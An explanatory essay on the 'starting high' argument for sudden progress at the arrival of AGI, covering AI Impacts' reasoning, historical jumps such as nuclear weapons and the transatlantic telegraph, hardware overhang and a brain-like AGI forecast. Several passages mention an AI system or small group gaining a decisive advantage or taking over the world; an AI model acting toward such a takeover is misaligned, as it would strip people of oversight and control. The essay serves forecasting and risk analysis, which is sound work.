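# The "starting high" argument for discontinuous AI progress

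## What "starting high" means and where the argument comes from

"Starting high" is one proposed reason to expect a sudden technological jump when developers build the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. New technologies usually start weak. The first plane, for instance, couldn't fly far or fast. The argument is that the first working AGI might instead be powerful enough to change the world, with no weaker versions before it.

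The name "starting high" comes from AI Impacts, a nonprofit research group that Paul Christiano and Katja Grace founded in 2014, according to the EA Forum's *AI Impacts* entry. Grace (2022) describes the group's website as, among other things, an online library of best guesses about the future of AI. Big questions on the site, such as the likelihood of a sudden jump near human level, depend on smaller ones, such as whether penicillin abruptly changed the course of syphilis.

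The argument appears in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, a review that AI Impacts published in February 2018 and last updated in May 2020. In the first part, AI Impacts sets aside everything special about AI and considers how often any technology leaps far ahead of its past trend. It takes this base rate to be very low. The second part covers eleven reasons why AGI might be an exception, including that humans pulled far ahead of other apes in a short stretch of evolution and that intelligence may depend on a single simple algorithm. "Starting high" is the seventh. AI Impacts found none of the eleven convincing, but called the question open because many people who have thought about it disagree.

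*Will AI see sudden progress?* (Grace, 2018), published the day after the review, explains why the group made the list. People had argued for years about whether advanced AI would let a small group of people or AI systems take over the world, and hardly anyone had changed anyone else's mind. Much of the evidence seemed to be in private conversations, so Grace wanted it in writing. Christiano had the same idea, and his essay, *Takeoff speeds* (2018), is dated the same day as her post. In a podcast interview, *AI's Future and Impacts with Katja Grace* (Filan, 2021), Grace said the list was meant to include every argument the group had heard, with the counterarguments it could think of. "Starting high" is therefore AI Impacts' reconstruction of an argument other people were making, written by people who doubted it.

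### How AI Impacts measures a jump

A metric is any measured quantity on which a technology can improve, such as speed, cost or explosive power per kilogram. AI Impacts calls a single advance a discontinuity when it improves a metric well beyond its past trend, and measures its size by how many years of earlier progress it equals.

If a metric that has grown 5% a year suddenly doubles, it has jumped ahead by about 14 years of progress at the old rate. Doubling at that rate takes n years, where 1.05^n = 2, so n = ln 2 / ln 1.05, or about 14.2.

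AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* adds a correction for the time since the last measurement. In its example of a linear trend, a metric stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. A new development takes it to 800. The extra 200 units equal 100 years of progress, and subtracting the five years that have passed leaves a discontinuity of 95 years. A technology that stands still for a century and then makes up all the expected progress at once has therefore only returned to its trend, and AI Impacts counts no discontinuity.

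A discontinuity of more than ten years' progress counts as "substantial", and one of more than a hundred as "large". The review illustrates the measure with a 2007 jump in the ratings of the best chess programs, which equaled a little over five years' progress.

The number depends a good deal on which trend the researcher chooses. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), the companion project that looked for jumps in the history of technology, includes the SS Great Eastern, a giant nineteenth-century steamship. The ship was around 400 years ahead of its time if ship sizes had been growing exponentially, but 11 or 13 years ahead if they had been following a hyperbola, a curve whose growth rate keeps rising.

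A year of progress is also a much larger improvement on a steep trend than on a shallow one. A doubling counts as 14 years of progress if the metric grows 5% a year, but as only one year if it already doubles annually. This matters for AI because its trends are steep. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Anthropic's 2026 model Claude Mythos Preview, uses the same kind of measure on an index that combines many AI tests. Eight months of progress in two is about six months ahead of the trend, which may startle people who work with AI but is far below AI Impacts' ten-year threshold.

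### Why the measure fails at zero

Measuring a jump in years of progress at the past rate requires a past trend with some progress in it. AI Impacts gives the example of the Xootr, a brand of scooter. On the first day of production, the number of Xootr scooters presumably went from zero to one. The earlier rate of progress was zero, so no number of years at that rate would have produced a scooter, and the jump is infinitely large by this measure. The same is true of the first unit of any product.

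Counting these cases would have filled the review with infinite discontinuities and made its base rate useless, so AI Impacts left them out and wrote that it meant to treat them separately. The group's later methodology has much the same effect, because it scores a data point only if there are at least two earlier points to set a trend.

The exclusion is sensible for scooters, because the fact that a brand did not exist and then did teaches us little. AI Impacts notes that the effect fades as the metric gets more general. It expects miles per dollar to be jumpier on a Xootr than on scooters of all kinds, and jumpier on scooters than across all means of transport. A measure like the last is a broader metric, meaning one that is older, more general, and already changing before the new product arrived. AI Impacts' main objection to "starting high" depends on broader metrics.

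But the low base rate applies only to metrics that were already improving. Because the review excluded the day each metric first rose above zero, the rate doesn't show how high metrics tend to be on that day. The "starting high" argument is about those excluded cases.

### The argument, premise by premise

Set out in order, the argument runs:

1. The first version of a new technology always takes some metrics from zero to a positive number.
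2. Some of those first values are large.
3. The rarity of ordinary discontinuities says nothing about these cases, because the base rate excludes them.
4. AGI is especially likely to begin high on metrics that matter to society.

From these it follows that the first AGI could bring a sudden and very large change, however rare jumps are in ongoing trends.

The first premise is nearly true by definition, but it covers more than the number of units. In AI Impacts' example, the first roller coaster raised the number of roller coasters from zero to one. It also raised "most joy caused by a roller coaster" from zero to some positive amount, and people might care about that metric. Since a new technology can introduce metrics like this, how high they start is a substantive question.

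The evidence for the second premise is the first plane, which was 40 feet wide. Nobody had first flown one only slightly larger than an albatross, so the width of flying machines started high. Hardly anyone cared about width, as AI Impacts itself says, and the same plane started low on range, speed and altitude. The argument is that if unimportant metrics can start high, important ones might too. This shows that an important metric could start high, but not how often that happens.

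"High" is also hard to define here. A first version can't be measured in years of past progress because there was none, so AI Impacts defines "high" relative to social impact. This is reasonable, but it replaces a number with a judgment, so two people could disagree about whether the same first version started high.

Someone who accepts the third premise can no longer dismiss a sudden AGI by pointing to the low base rate. But they still don't know how often new technologies start high on important metrics, or whether AGI is more likely to do so than other technologies. The argument therefore depends almost entirely on the fourth premise, for which the review lists three reasons.

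One argument is that AGI would be the first member of an unusually new class of things, so it is unusually likely to allow progress on metrics where nobody has made any before. This is a reason to expect more metrics to rise above zero, but it doesn't obviously imply that their first nonzero values will be far above zero.

Another source of the argument is the impact of mature AGI. Mature AGI would be far beyond present abilities in many respects so, on this reasoning, even the most basic working version should be unusually powerful. This assumes some link between how good a technology eventually becomes and how good it is at first. That link can't be taken for granted, since planes became very important even though the first one barely flew.

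The last reason is that AGI may either work well or not work at all. AI Impacts says it does not understand the basis for this claim well enough to relay it, but offers two guesses. Perhaps AGI needs so few insights, or such simple ones, that anyone with a partial version will soon have a complete one. Or perhaps progress is steady in some technical sense but passes through precursors (earlier, weaker systems of the same kind, or ones built from most of the same ideas) that are useless, as half a word processor is useless to a writer. In the second case, engineers would see gradual progress, while everyone else would see no progress and then a sudden jump.

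This is awkward because the argument depends most on the third reason. The first AGI could be novel and have distant descendants that transform the world, yet still be slow, unreliable and worse than a competent office worker. Only the third reason, the claim about poor versions, rules that out. Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, later argued at length about whether weaker versions come first.

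Grace gave Filan an example of how a metric could start high. Suppose programmers have spent decades improving chess programs, and then somebody writes one for "shmess", an invented game much like chess. The quality of shmess programs might go from zero to very good at once. Filan asked whether that would still point to some core insight about shmess. Grace thought most of the skill would have come from the chess work, and that a team starting on shmess from nothing would have needed about as long as chess took. So a metric can start high without anyone making a great discovery, if people built up the ability while working on something else. A related possibility is a hardware overhang, in which the computers to run many powerful systems already exist before anyone has the software.

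Two other arguments in the review also need something like a high start. The first is that a developer with a single AGI could quickly make a huge number of copies. AI Impacts answers that this is true of all software. A new audio player can spread to millions of machines without dramatic effect, because on each one it replaces a slightly worse audio player. The second argument is that finding and training an AGI probably takes far more computing power than running it, so the hardware for a great many copies would be ready from the start. AI Impacts gives the same answer, but adds that mass copying would matter if the first AGI were already far better than whatever people had been using for the same problems.

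### Sudden, fast and soon

People often confuse three claims about AI progress: that it will jump above its past trend, that it will be fast, and that powerful AI will arrive soon.

Suppose a metric stands at 100 and has always grown 5% a year. If a new machine scores 200 tomorrow, that is a jump of 14 years. Suppose instead that growth rises to 10% in the first year, 20% in the second and 40% in the third. The metric reaches about 185 in three years, which would have taken more than twelve years on the old trend. This is very fast, but each year's result is less than a year ahead of what the previous year's growth rate would predict. Either scenario could begin at any time, whether next month or in 2060.

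Sudden progress is hard to distinguish from fast progress when measurements are far apart. Someone who looked only at the start and end of those three years would see something much like a jump. Grace admitted to Filan that it is not quite clear what counts as progress happening "in one go". Sudden and fast progress can also occur together. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compared reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, with models that do not. On three measures taken together, the best fit showed a one-off jump in performance for reasoning models and a trend two to three times as steep as that of other models. A fourth measure showed no acceleration.

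In an intelligence explosion, AI improves AI research and so speeds up its own improvement. Strictly speaking, this counts as "fast", since each step is only a little quicker than the one before. Grace pointed out to Filan that it may still need a jump to start. If such an explosion began suddenly, AI's help with AI research must have gone from poor to very good quite abruptly.

The term "slow takeoff" has made the confusion worse. "Takeoff" is the period in which AI goes from modest to overwhelming effects on the world, and many writers have called a smooth takeoff "slow". *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* argues that readers take "slow" as a claim about calendar time, when a smooth takeoff could well take less time than a sudden one.

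It is also unclear what is supposed to jump. In *Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, says that people who use the word "discontinuity" to describe his views usually misread them. He expects different groups to build AI in different ways, and some of the new systems to improve extremely steeply just after they first come online, much as a search engine goes quickly from not working to working a little. Grace replied that she usually means one system doing much better than the system before it. She cares about jumps during a single system's training only if the finished product is a jump over its predecessor. The "starting high" argument needs Grace's sense of the word, except that the first system has no predecessor.

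### Why a jump would matter

AI Impacts describes two main consequences of a large discontinuity. It could give one party a decisive strategic advantage, a lead too big for anyone else to resist. It could also make a single deployment the critical event that developers had to get right. Both arguably need a large jump, because with gradual progress rivals would have systems nearly as good, and mistakes would show up first in weaker versions. Grace thinks someone could take over the world without a step change in anything, though she considers it less likely.

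How people should prepare also depends on whether progress is gradual. Gradual progress would give them some warning and perhaps better tools for responding. Filan remarked that if AGI could arrive out of the blue any day, people could only stay constantly vigilant. A high start would be an especially bad case of this, because forecasters can't extrapolate from a metric that has always been zero. Before an ordinary discontinuity, they at least have a trend to watch, even if it misleads them.

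## AI Impacts' objection and the historical record

The base rate for jumps leaves out metrics that stood at zero, so it seems to tell us nothing about high starts. AI Impacts' main objection is that it applies anyway, by an indirect route. In full, the reasoning runs:

1. If a new metric matters, that is because it helps people get something they already wanted.
2. People were already getting some of it by other means, so there is a broader metric with a history of progress.
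3. A technology that starts high enough on the new metric to matter will also push the broader metric far above its trend.
4. Jumps like that are rare.
5. So high starts that matter are rare too.

AI Impacts finds it hard to see how a new trait in an AGI could revolutionize the economy without a sudden change in something people already measured, such as the ability to turn resources into profit. The first roller coaster may have started high on joy caused by roller coasters, but people already had other ways of enjoying themselves, so total enjoyment presumably didn't rise sharply. On this view, it is no coincidence that the known examples of high starts, such as the width of the first plane, are mostly trivial.

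The objection recasts "AGI will start high" as a claim about an ordinary discontinuity in a broader metric that has a past trend. This doesn't rule out a high start. How unlikely one is depends on how rare such discontinuities are and on which broader metric one picks.

The choice of metric matters because a leap in one part of a large total may barely change the total. Tomasik, in *Artificial general intelligence as a continuation of existing software and societal trends*, imagines an economy of 100 equally important components. In one year, one of them grows by 10,000% and the rest by 2%, so the whole economy grows by a factor of 0.01 × 101 + 0.99 × 1.02, or about 2. That would still be a big jump, since an economy growing 2% a year takes 35 years to double. But if the one component had grown tenfold, which would be extraordinary for any industry, the total would have risen by only 11%.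 That is about five years' growth, which AI Impacts wouldn't count as a substantial discontinuity.

Tomasik takes this as a reason to expect gradual progress in AI. He suspects that intelligence, like an economy, comes from many interacting parts, whereas flight and nuclear weapons came from insights into fairly simple physics. But the same arithmetic also weakens AI Impacts' objection, because a technology could start very high on something important while the broadest metrics barely moved. AI Impacts could answer that such a start wouldn't affect society much, which seems right for most products, but influence isn't always proportional to economic size. Weapons are a small part of most economies and can still decide a war. AI Impacts concedes that it may not have looked properly at how unusual new technologies affect very broad metrics.

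### The other objections and the verdict

AI Impacts also replies to the idea that a technology with a great future should have an impressive beginning. It knew of no general tendency for technologies that become important to begin with larger jumps, though it hadn't searched for one. Of the jumps of more than ten years' progress that it had documented by 2018, it considered only nuclear weapons arguably very important. The others involved high-temperature superconductors, rocket cars and somewhat faster planes.

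Another reply addresses the claim that AGI will either work well or not at all. If an ideal AGI would be much smarter than a human, then humans are examples of general intelligence that works without being ideal. Humans also reached their present level without immediately going far beyond it, though AI Impacts acknowledges that people usually attribute this to the limits of brains as hardware. Engineers can add computers much more easily than evolution can enlarge brains. The human example shows that weaker general intelligences can exist, but it doesn't show that developers would build one first, and even an AI only as capable as a person could change the world.

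AI Impacts concluded that it is unlikely that any technology starts high on an interesting metric, and that AGI doesn't seem especially likely to do so. It named three findings that would make the argument more convincing:

- a flaw in the inference from a high start to a jump in broader metrics, such as a counterexample
- historical data showing that technologies that proved valuable tended to start high or cause discontinuities
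- further arguments that AGI in particular is likely to start high

### How rare are large jumps?

Two years after the review, AI Impacts had much better historical data. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reported on 37 technological trends. Ten events had each clearly contributed more than a century's worth of progress to at least one of them:

- the Pyramid of Djoser (height of structures)
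- the SS Great Eastern (size of ships)
- the first and second working transatlantic telegraph cables (speed of messages)
- the first nonstop transatlantic flight (speed of travel)
- the George Washington Bridge (length of span)
- nuclear weapons (explosive power by weight)
- the Paris Gun, a German gun of the First World War (altitude)
- the first intercontinental ballistic missile (speed of delivering a weapon)
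- the superconductor YBa2Cu3O7 (operating temperature)

About a third of the trends (32%) had at least one of these large, clear jumps. The researchers looked for trends that might contain jumps and offered a bounty for suggestions, so AI Impacts (2015) treats the results as only a loose upper bound on how often jumps happen in similar trends.

Whether this fits with the "extremely low base rate" in the 2018 review depends on how one counts. The average trend had a large, clear jump about once in a thousand years, and only 1.4% of new data points were jumps of this kind. Those rates are low, especially for a sample that favors jumps, but the same jumps accounted for about 14% of the progress in the average trend. Grace wrote that discontinuities were more common than she had previously thought, "though still not that common". AI Impacts last updated its review a month later and kept the phrase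 "extremely low", which seems too strong.

*A prior for technological discontinuities* gives a rough check from a less selective sample. Nuño Sempere took 50 technologies that he considered close to randomly chosen and judged that between four and twelve of them (8% to 24%) had a big discontinuity at some point. Among technologies that had one, the chance in any given year was about 1%. Sempere relied on brief histories and his own sense of what counts as big, so his figures aren't directly comparable with AI Impacts' measurements in years, but they suggest that big jumps are uncommon but not extremely rare.

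Neither study gives the rate at which new kinds of technology cause jumps. That rate matters most here because the arrival of AGI would be the arrival of a new kind of technology, rather than an average year in an average trend. Around half of Grace's ten events were arrivals of this sort, including the first cable, the nonstop flight, the bomb and the missile. To turn this into a probability, someone would also need to count the new kinds of technology that caused no jump, a question Grace left open.

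The data on where jumps happen are more favorable to AI Impacts. The researchers separated features of a product, such as the size of a ship, from measures closer to its main purpose. They counted 32 large jumps, some of them less certain, in 16 trends for product features, and none in six trends for product performance. They also found none in the three trends that tried to capture net value after costs, but those were hard to measure and the researchers could easily have missed some. This pattern is roughly what we would expect if people work hardest on what they care about, and so use up the available improvements one by one.

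The record doesn't show that valuable technologies tend to start with jumps, either. The Great Eastern never filled its cargo holds and ran at a loss for years. The Paris Gun fired small shells too inaccurately to hit anything smaller than a city. Penicillin was enormously valuable, but it caused no discontinuity that the researchers could find in syphilis deaths or treatment. Grace's impression was that fame and discontinuity are neither closely connected nor entirely unrelated. The trends weren't chosen to test this, though, so the record isn't strong evidence against a connection.

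One pattern in the study does support the "starting high" argument. Gradual progress on every technical measure can produce a sudden jump when it crosses a threshold. The Wright brothers' 1903 plane flew at about 30 miles per hour, not much faster than the ocean liners of the day, and no plane could cross the Atlantic nonstop until engineers had extended range to about 1,600 miles. By the time John Alcock and Arthur Brown crossed in 1919, planes had been getting faster for sixteen years, and theirs was about four times as fast as the record liner. The speed of nonstop transatlantic flights therefore started high, even though the first planes were slow. Intercontinental missiles followed a similar course. Grace points out that anyone watching rocket speeds climb could plausibly have predicted the jump, so people can have some warning even when a metric starts high.

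### Nuclear weapons

People most often cite nuclear weapons as the counterexample to gradual progress. An explosive's "relative effectiveness factor" is the number of kilograms of TNT needed to do the same job as one kilogram of the explosive. Over about a thousand years, this factor rose from around 0.5 to around 2. Fat Man, the Nagasaki bomb, had a factor of about 4,500. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* puts the jump at about 7,000 years of progress, and at more than 3,000 years on other reasonable readings of the trend.

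Grace (2015), in *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, suggests two reasons for this. Materials store roughly a hundred thousand times more nuclear energy than chemical energy by weight. The first bombs could still have been weak if they used that energy very inefficiently, just as the first jet cars to beat ordinary cars were only slightly faster. But a nuclear chain reaction also needs a critical mass of material, and Grace thought this made weak bombs more or less impossible. A commenter replied that very weak nuclear weapons do exist, such as the American Davy Crockett, which had a yield of about 10 tons of TNT. It is less clear whether a weak bomb would have been easier to build in 1945.

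The jump looks quite different in terms of cost. AI Impacts compared how much different explosives cost for the same explosive energy, in 2014 dollars:

| Explosive | Cost per ton of TNT equivalent |
|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate, 1920 | $5,600 |
| TNT, 1920 | $10,500 |
| Early atomic bombs, cost of producing one more | $16,800 |
| Early atomic bombs, including development | $111,000 |
| US plan of 2013 for 3,000 new weapons | about $400 |

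The first atomic bombs were not cheap, and nuclear explosives became so only later. AI Impacts calls the evidence weak, partly because the prices for conventional explosives cover only the material, while those for atomic bombs cover much more.

In its review, AI Impacts cites the bomb in support of a more general argument that extra effort offsets expected gains. Suppose current guns fire bullets at 100 meters per second, and a gun that could fire at just over 500 would be a hundred times more useful than one that fires at just under 500. Buyers would pay a hundred times as much for the faster gun, so manufacturers would spend nearly a hundred times as much to make it. Bullet speed might jump when the gun arrived, but its price would rise along with its usefulness, so value for money would hardly change. If this is right, economic value should grow more smoothly than technical performance.

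But manufacturers can only spend money on a payoff they foresee. Grace (2015), in *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, notes that a few years before the bomb, even most physicists didn't think it possible. Nobody had considered the investment and decided to wait until it was cheaper. Once the US government took the idea seriously, it spent the equivalent of about 1% of a year's GDP. Grace's other post offers a different explanation for the high cost. The bomb may have been a very good deal from the start, with America paying extra to have it before the war ended. In that case, cost-effectiveness didn't jump partly because the bomb happened to be developed during the war.

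A further reply is that cost per unit of explosive energy is the wrong measure. Grace herself thought that destruction per dollar would be better, and the effect on the chance of winning the war better still. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey, an official 1946 study of the air war, estimated that doing the same damage to Hiroshima with conventional weapons would have taken 220 B-29 bombers carrying 2,100 tons of bombs. As a rough comparison, that tonnage would have cost about $22 million at the price of TNT in the table, against some $335 million for one atomic bomb. The atomic bomb was therefore an expensive way to destroy a city, counting only the explosives. But it needed one plane instead of 220, and planes and crews cost far more than the bombs they carry.

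Even so, the United States could already destroy a city in a night. According to the Survey, the Tokyo raid of March 9, 1945 killed or injured about 185,000 people, more than its estimate for Hiroshima. The Survey also judged that Japan would have surrendered by the end of 1945 without the atomic bombs. If that is right, the bombs brought victory forward by months at most. But Tomasik suggests that the United States could perhaps have taken over the world while it was the only country with nuclear weapons, had it wanted to.

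The first nuclear weapons were either thousands of years ahead of the trend or not ahead at all, depending on the metric. This is a weakness in AI Impacts' objection, because people who choose the metric afterwards can nearly always find a broader one that moved smoothly or another that jumped, whichever supports their side. A fair test would require both sides to agree on the metric in advance.

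### The transatlantic telegraph

The telegraph is arguably a better test, because people had wanted faster messages across the Atlantic for centuries and were already sending them by ship. Ships were the only way until 1858, and they took more than a week. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* counts the first cable as a jump of about 2,085 years for a 140-character message. Transatlantic telegraphy started high and the broader metric jumped with it, as AI Impacts' reasoning predicts, but the case fits less well with its claim that this hardly ever happens to metrics that matter.

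The cable worked poorly. A 98-word message from Queen Victoria took about 16 hours to transmit. Grace calculated that at that rate, a ship would have been faster for any message longer than about 1,400 words. The cable lasted three to six weeks, depending on the account, and after it failed, messages went by ship again for eight years. The second working cable, in 1866, was another jump of about 1,335 years, and this time the service lasted. Businesses paid five to ten dollars a word to use it, according to American Heritage's *Time Machine* (2026), so they clearly valued the speed highly.

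The jump disappears on a different broad metric of telecommunications performance, the amount of information a system can carry per second multiplied by the distance it can carry it. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020) finds no jump of more than ten years in this metric between 1840 and 2015, although the page carries a notice that it contains uncorrected errors. Telegraphs already worked on land, and the Atlantic cable was slow by comparison. The metric that did jump would still have mattered to a merchant waiting for a price from London.

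### What first versions are usually like

Korzekwa (2022), one of the researchers on the historical study, drew on the same research in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*. He found that the first version of a major technology is almost always so bad that it has little or no practical value. The first steamship to cross the Atlantic was slower than a fast sailing ship. On the first nonstop transatlantic flight, Alcock and Brown took the shortest reasonable route and crash-landed in Ireland. The first apparatus for purifying penicillin didn't make enough to save the first patient, and the first laser didn't produce a spot bright enough to photograph for publication.

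This is compatible with large jumps, since a machine can break one record and be poor in every other respect. Korzekwa argues that this happens because inventors racing to a milestone improve whatever they need to reach it and sacrifice the rest. Alcock and Brown, for example, crossed the ocean in a modified bomber that didn't have to carry bombs. Theodore Maiman seems to have won the race to build a laser partly because his rivals were attempting more practical designs, which were harder to get right.

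Even if the first version of a technology is bad, it may improve quickly. The brightest artificial light doubled in intensity about every ten years from 1800 to 1945. After the invention of the laser in 1960, it doubled about every six months for more than 15 years. If AGI followed this pattern, people would see a weak version first, but might not have much time to learn from it.

Korzekwa didn't test these patterns statistically, and most of the technologies he looked at had first come up as candidates for discontinuities. He estimated a roughly 50% chance that at least one of his four main claims is mostly wrong.

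The clearest exception Korzekwa knows of is the nuclear bomb. He thinks the scientists of the Manhattan Project, left to themselves, would probably have built a test device that was useless as a weapon. But they were working in secret, in a hurry and with extremely scarce materials, so they solved many of the practical problems before they tested anything. He concludes that a multibillion-dollar AI effort, by a government for example, might produce a first version that is already powerful enough to be a major global risk.

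## Hardware overhang and new paradigms as routes to a high start

The first AGI could also start high without a huge, secret project behind it. In the hardware overhang scenario, powerful computers are already common and only an idea is missing, so a small team that finds the idea might have a very capable system almost at once. The alternative, according to AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang*, is that the software comes first, while hardware is still expensive. The first powerful AI would then cost a great deal to run and stay rare for a while.

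AI Impacts covers hardware overhang on a separate page, and the idea also comes up in the review's two arguments about mass copying, headed "deployment scaling" and "train vs. test". The entry on "starting high" doesn't discuss it.

### Copies, speed and size

Suppose the price of computing power halves every two years, and someone writes the software for a human-level AI 20 years after a large project could first have afforded to run it. The price has halved ten times by then, so the same money buys roughly 1,000 (2^10) times as much computing power.

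The project could use the spare hardware to run 1,000 copies of its AI. Like 1,000 equally able people, the copies could finish a job quickly if they could divide it up, but none would be cleverer than the original.

Surplus hardware could instead run one copy of the AI faster. At 1,000 times human speed, a year's thinking would take less than nine hours. But 1,000 ordinary chips are not equivalent to one chip 1,000 times faster, so some of the surplus may not help. Most work also involves more than thinking. *Superintelligence 6* (2014), an online guide to a chapter of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), mentions the writer Kevin Kelly's objection that slower processes would soon hold up faster thought.

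Or the project could build a bigger system, which might have ideas that no number of smaller ones would. How much this helps depends on how quickly ability rises with computing power. Developers also usually have to train a bigger system first, whereas copies need no further training.

Salamon (2011), writing for the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), already listed speed and copying as separate advantages. She argues that if software is the bottleneck, then by the time anyone has designed AIs, there may be enough hardware for them to think far faster than humans do.

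### The argument from a late insight

Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, begin with a forecast by several AI researchers. Hardware more powerful than the human brain would become cheap within a few decades, human-level software would follow within another two decades, and so human-level AI would probably exist before 2060. Critics usually attack the second step, because people could have cheap hardware and still not know how to write the software. In *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), his summary of a talk the two gave, Sandberg notes that hardware had improved about a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science had grown 20-fold, without an equally radical improvement in machine intelligence. Perhaps progress in AI depended on rare insights, which don't come much faster when more people look for them.

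Some researchers conclude that a late AGI would be more abrupt than an early one. If hardware is the bottleneck, researchers will build the first human-level AI when they can barely afford to run it, so they will have little computing power left for extra copies. Growth after that will depend on how fast hardware improves. If software is the bottleneck, hardware will keep accumulating while researchers are stuck, and as soon as they succeed they can run many copies, or faster or larger versions.

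Sandberg writes that it looks hard to argue coherently for a late but smooth transition. This claim seems too strong. If the software improved gradually, people would use the spare hardware to run each weak version as it appeared, and the transition could be late and smooth. An overhang leads to a jump only if the last software improvement is large.

Bostrom makes this assumption explicit. He models the growth of machine intelligence as

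rate of improvement = optimization power / recalcitrance,

where optimization power is the effort going into improving the system and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If recalcitrance falls to a tenth and effort stays the same, progress becomes ten times as fast. In *Superintelligence*, he suggests that recalcitrance could be very low if one key insight eludes programmers until everything else is ready. The AI might then "leapfrog from below to radically above human level".

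A comment on *Superintelligence 6* replies that a late key insight is conceivable but seems rare on a large scale, and that one could raise the same possibility about any project. To show that the scenario is likely, someone would have to explain why intelligence in particular should depend on one last idea.

### Why copying can't create a jump

AI Impacts' reply to "deployment scaling" is that copying can amplify a jump but can't create one. Suppose there is enough hardware to run 1,000 copies of a new program that does one unit of work per copy. If the same hardware was already running 1,000 copies of an older program that did 0.95 units each, total output rises from 950 to 1,000 units, or about 5%. If the older program did only 0.01 units per copy, the total rises from 10 to 1,000. These ratios don't depend on the number of copies.

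A lot depends on what counts as a unit of work, though. A program that gets 95% of the way through a job and then ruins it may be worth nothing to an employer, so the total amount of useful work could jump after a small technical improvement. AI Impacts also grants that if someone had developed human-level software in 2018, it might have spread quickly to a lot of hardware, because it would have been much better than whatever that hardware was doing. But such software would already have been a discontinuity by other measures.

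In a separate reply about size, AI Impacts argues that if using more hardware were a cheap way to get outsized gains, developers would have done it long before they reached AGI, and they would already be using enormous amounts. A comment on *Superintelligence 6* makes a similar point about knowledge. Bostrom had suggested that a human-level AI could improve quickly by reading the internet, but an AI that could read that fast would presumably have read most of it well before reaching human level. Language models have since followed roughly this course. Developers trained them on huge amounts of internet text long before they could do most human work.

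AI Impacts allows one exception. The opportunity to gain from more hardware might itself appear suddenly, for instance if someone discovered a single algorithm for intelligence. But then the algorithm would cause the jump, and the overhang would only make it bigger. AI Impacts considers the "one algorithm" idea weak, because people have invented many simple things and jumps are still rare. It would change its mind given both strong reasons to think that intelligence is simple even compared with other inventions and evidence that very simple inventions tend to cause jumps.

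### Looking for overhangs in other technologies

In AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger looked for historical precedents for overhang and found no good ones. He mainly wanted to know what would happen if governments paused AI development for some years while chips kept improving. He searched several hundred graphs for a steady trend, followed by a pause with an outside cause and then rapid growth back to the trend.

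The closest match was the land speed record. Nobody broke it between 1939 and 1947, and it didn't rise much until 1963. Engineers had developed jet engines for aircraft, but private buyers couldn't easily get them until after 1958. Once jet cars arrived, the record rose extremely fast for two years, but it didn't quite return to the old trend before stalling again. Heninger thinks someone might have built a jet car sooner if the record had been more important. Discussion of the article on the online forum LessWrong includes one other possible case, the US navy between the world wars, but the size of a navy depends more on international politics than on technology.

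Optical cables fit the pattern better. Their performance stalled because the next generation needed three changes at once, and then caught up with the trend. Heninger set this case aside because the delay came from within the technology itself, and he treats a new AI paradigm as a separate concern for the same reason. But for "starting high", the cables are probably the more useful comparison, since the missing piece would be within AI too. They show that progress can stall until several pieces are in place and then come quickly. However, the cables only returned to their trend, which AI Impacts doesn't count as a discontinuity.

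Heninger suggests several reasons why overhangs are uncommon. Governments seldom lift a ban completely, investors and students lose interest in a stalled field, and a pause reduces demand for the technology's main input. A reader of AI Impacts' blog objected that AI may be different because, while the bottleneck in many technologies is research into the technology itself, in AI it might be computing power, which will keep getting cheaper whether or not AI development pauses. Heninger's point about demand partly answers this, because AI is one of the main markets for the chips that provide this computing power.

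But that answer works only for a pause in AI as a whole. If progress on one kind of AI has stalled for lack of an idea while another kind is booming, spending on the second still adds chips that the first could use later. The companies now buying chips for language models could be building up hardware for a quite different kind of AI.

### Byrnes's new paradigm

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who trained as a physicist, expects something like this. Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, gives the fullest recent version of the missing-idea argument. He thinks that large language models (LLMs), which learn mostly by predicting human-written text, are the wrong kind of system for superintelligence, meaning AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. Sooner or later, he expects, somebody will discover a learning algorithm like the one in the human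 brain. His guesses about this "brain-like AGI" are:

- **Computing power:** about one consumer gaming chip, even for training from scratch. This is roughly a thousandth of what it took to train the best LLMs in 2022.
- **Research:** 0 to 30 person-years between the first impressive results and superintelligence. *AI 2027*, a well-known forecast based on LLMs, has millions of person-years for the same gap.
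- **Time:** 0 to 2 years from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence. At the low end, a single training run passes both points.
- **Arrival:** probably in 5 to 25 years, though he says nobody knows.

The research estimate starts when the new systems first do something impressive that LLMs can't, so it leaves out the work of inventing the new paradigm, which Byrnes expects to be hard. Weaker versions would exist before then, but as toy models and niche products that hardly anyone cared about. This is a high start in terms of social impact, similar to AI Impacts' suggestion that the precursors to AGI might be useless.

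Byrnes also expects an overhang, with enough chips already in the world to run hundreds of millions of AGIs at human speed. He doubts that developers would release any early version. Training would be so cheap that they wouldn't need revenue to pay for it, and an engineer's time would be better spent improving the system than selling it.

None of this requires AI to improve itself. In terms of Bostrom's formula, many people who expect a fast takeoff from LLMs think recalcitrance will be high but AI will supply enormous optimization power. Byrnes thinks recalcitrance will be low once researchers have the right paradigm, so ordinary human effort will be enough. Self-improvement might shorten the last part of the process, but by then the system would already be extremely capable.

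### Does the brain show that the algorithm exists?

Byrnes's main evidence is the human cortex, the brain's outer layer. He describes it as a more or less uniform learning algorithm, with about 100 million repeating units, that starts out knowing almost nothing. The instructions for the whole brain fit in a rather small genome, and little evolution separates us from chimpanzees. Yet humans used this same design, unmodified, to invent farming, science and rockets. Nobody knows how it works, so at least one very powerful learning algorithm has yet to be discovered.

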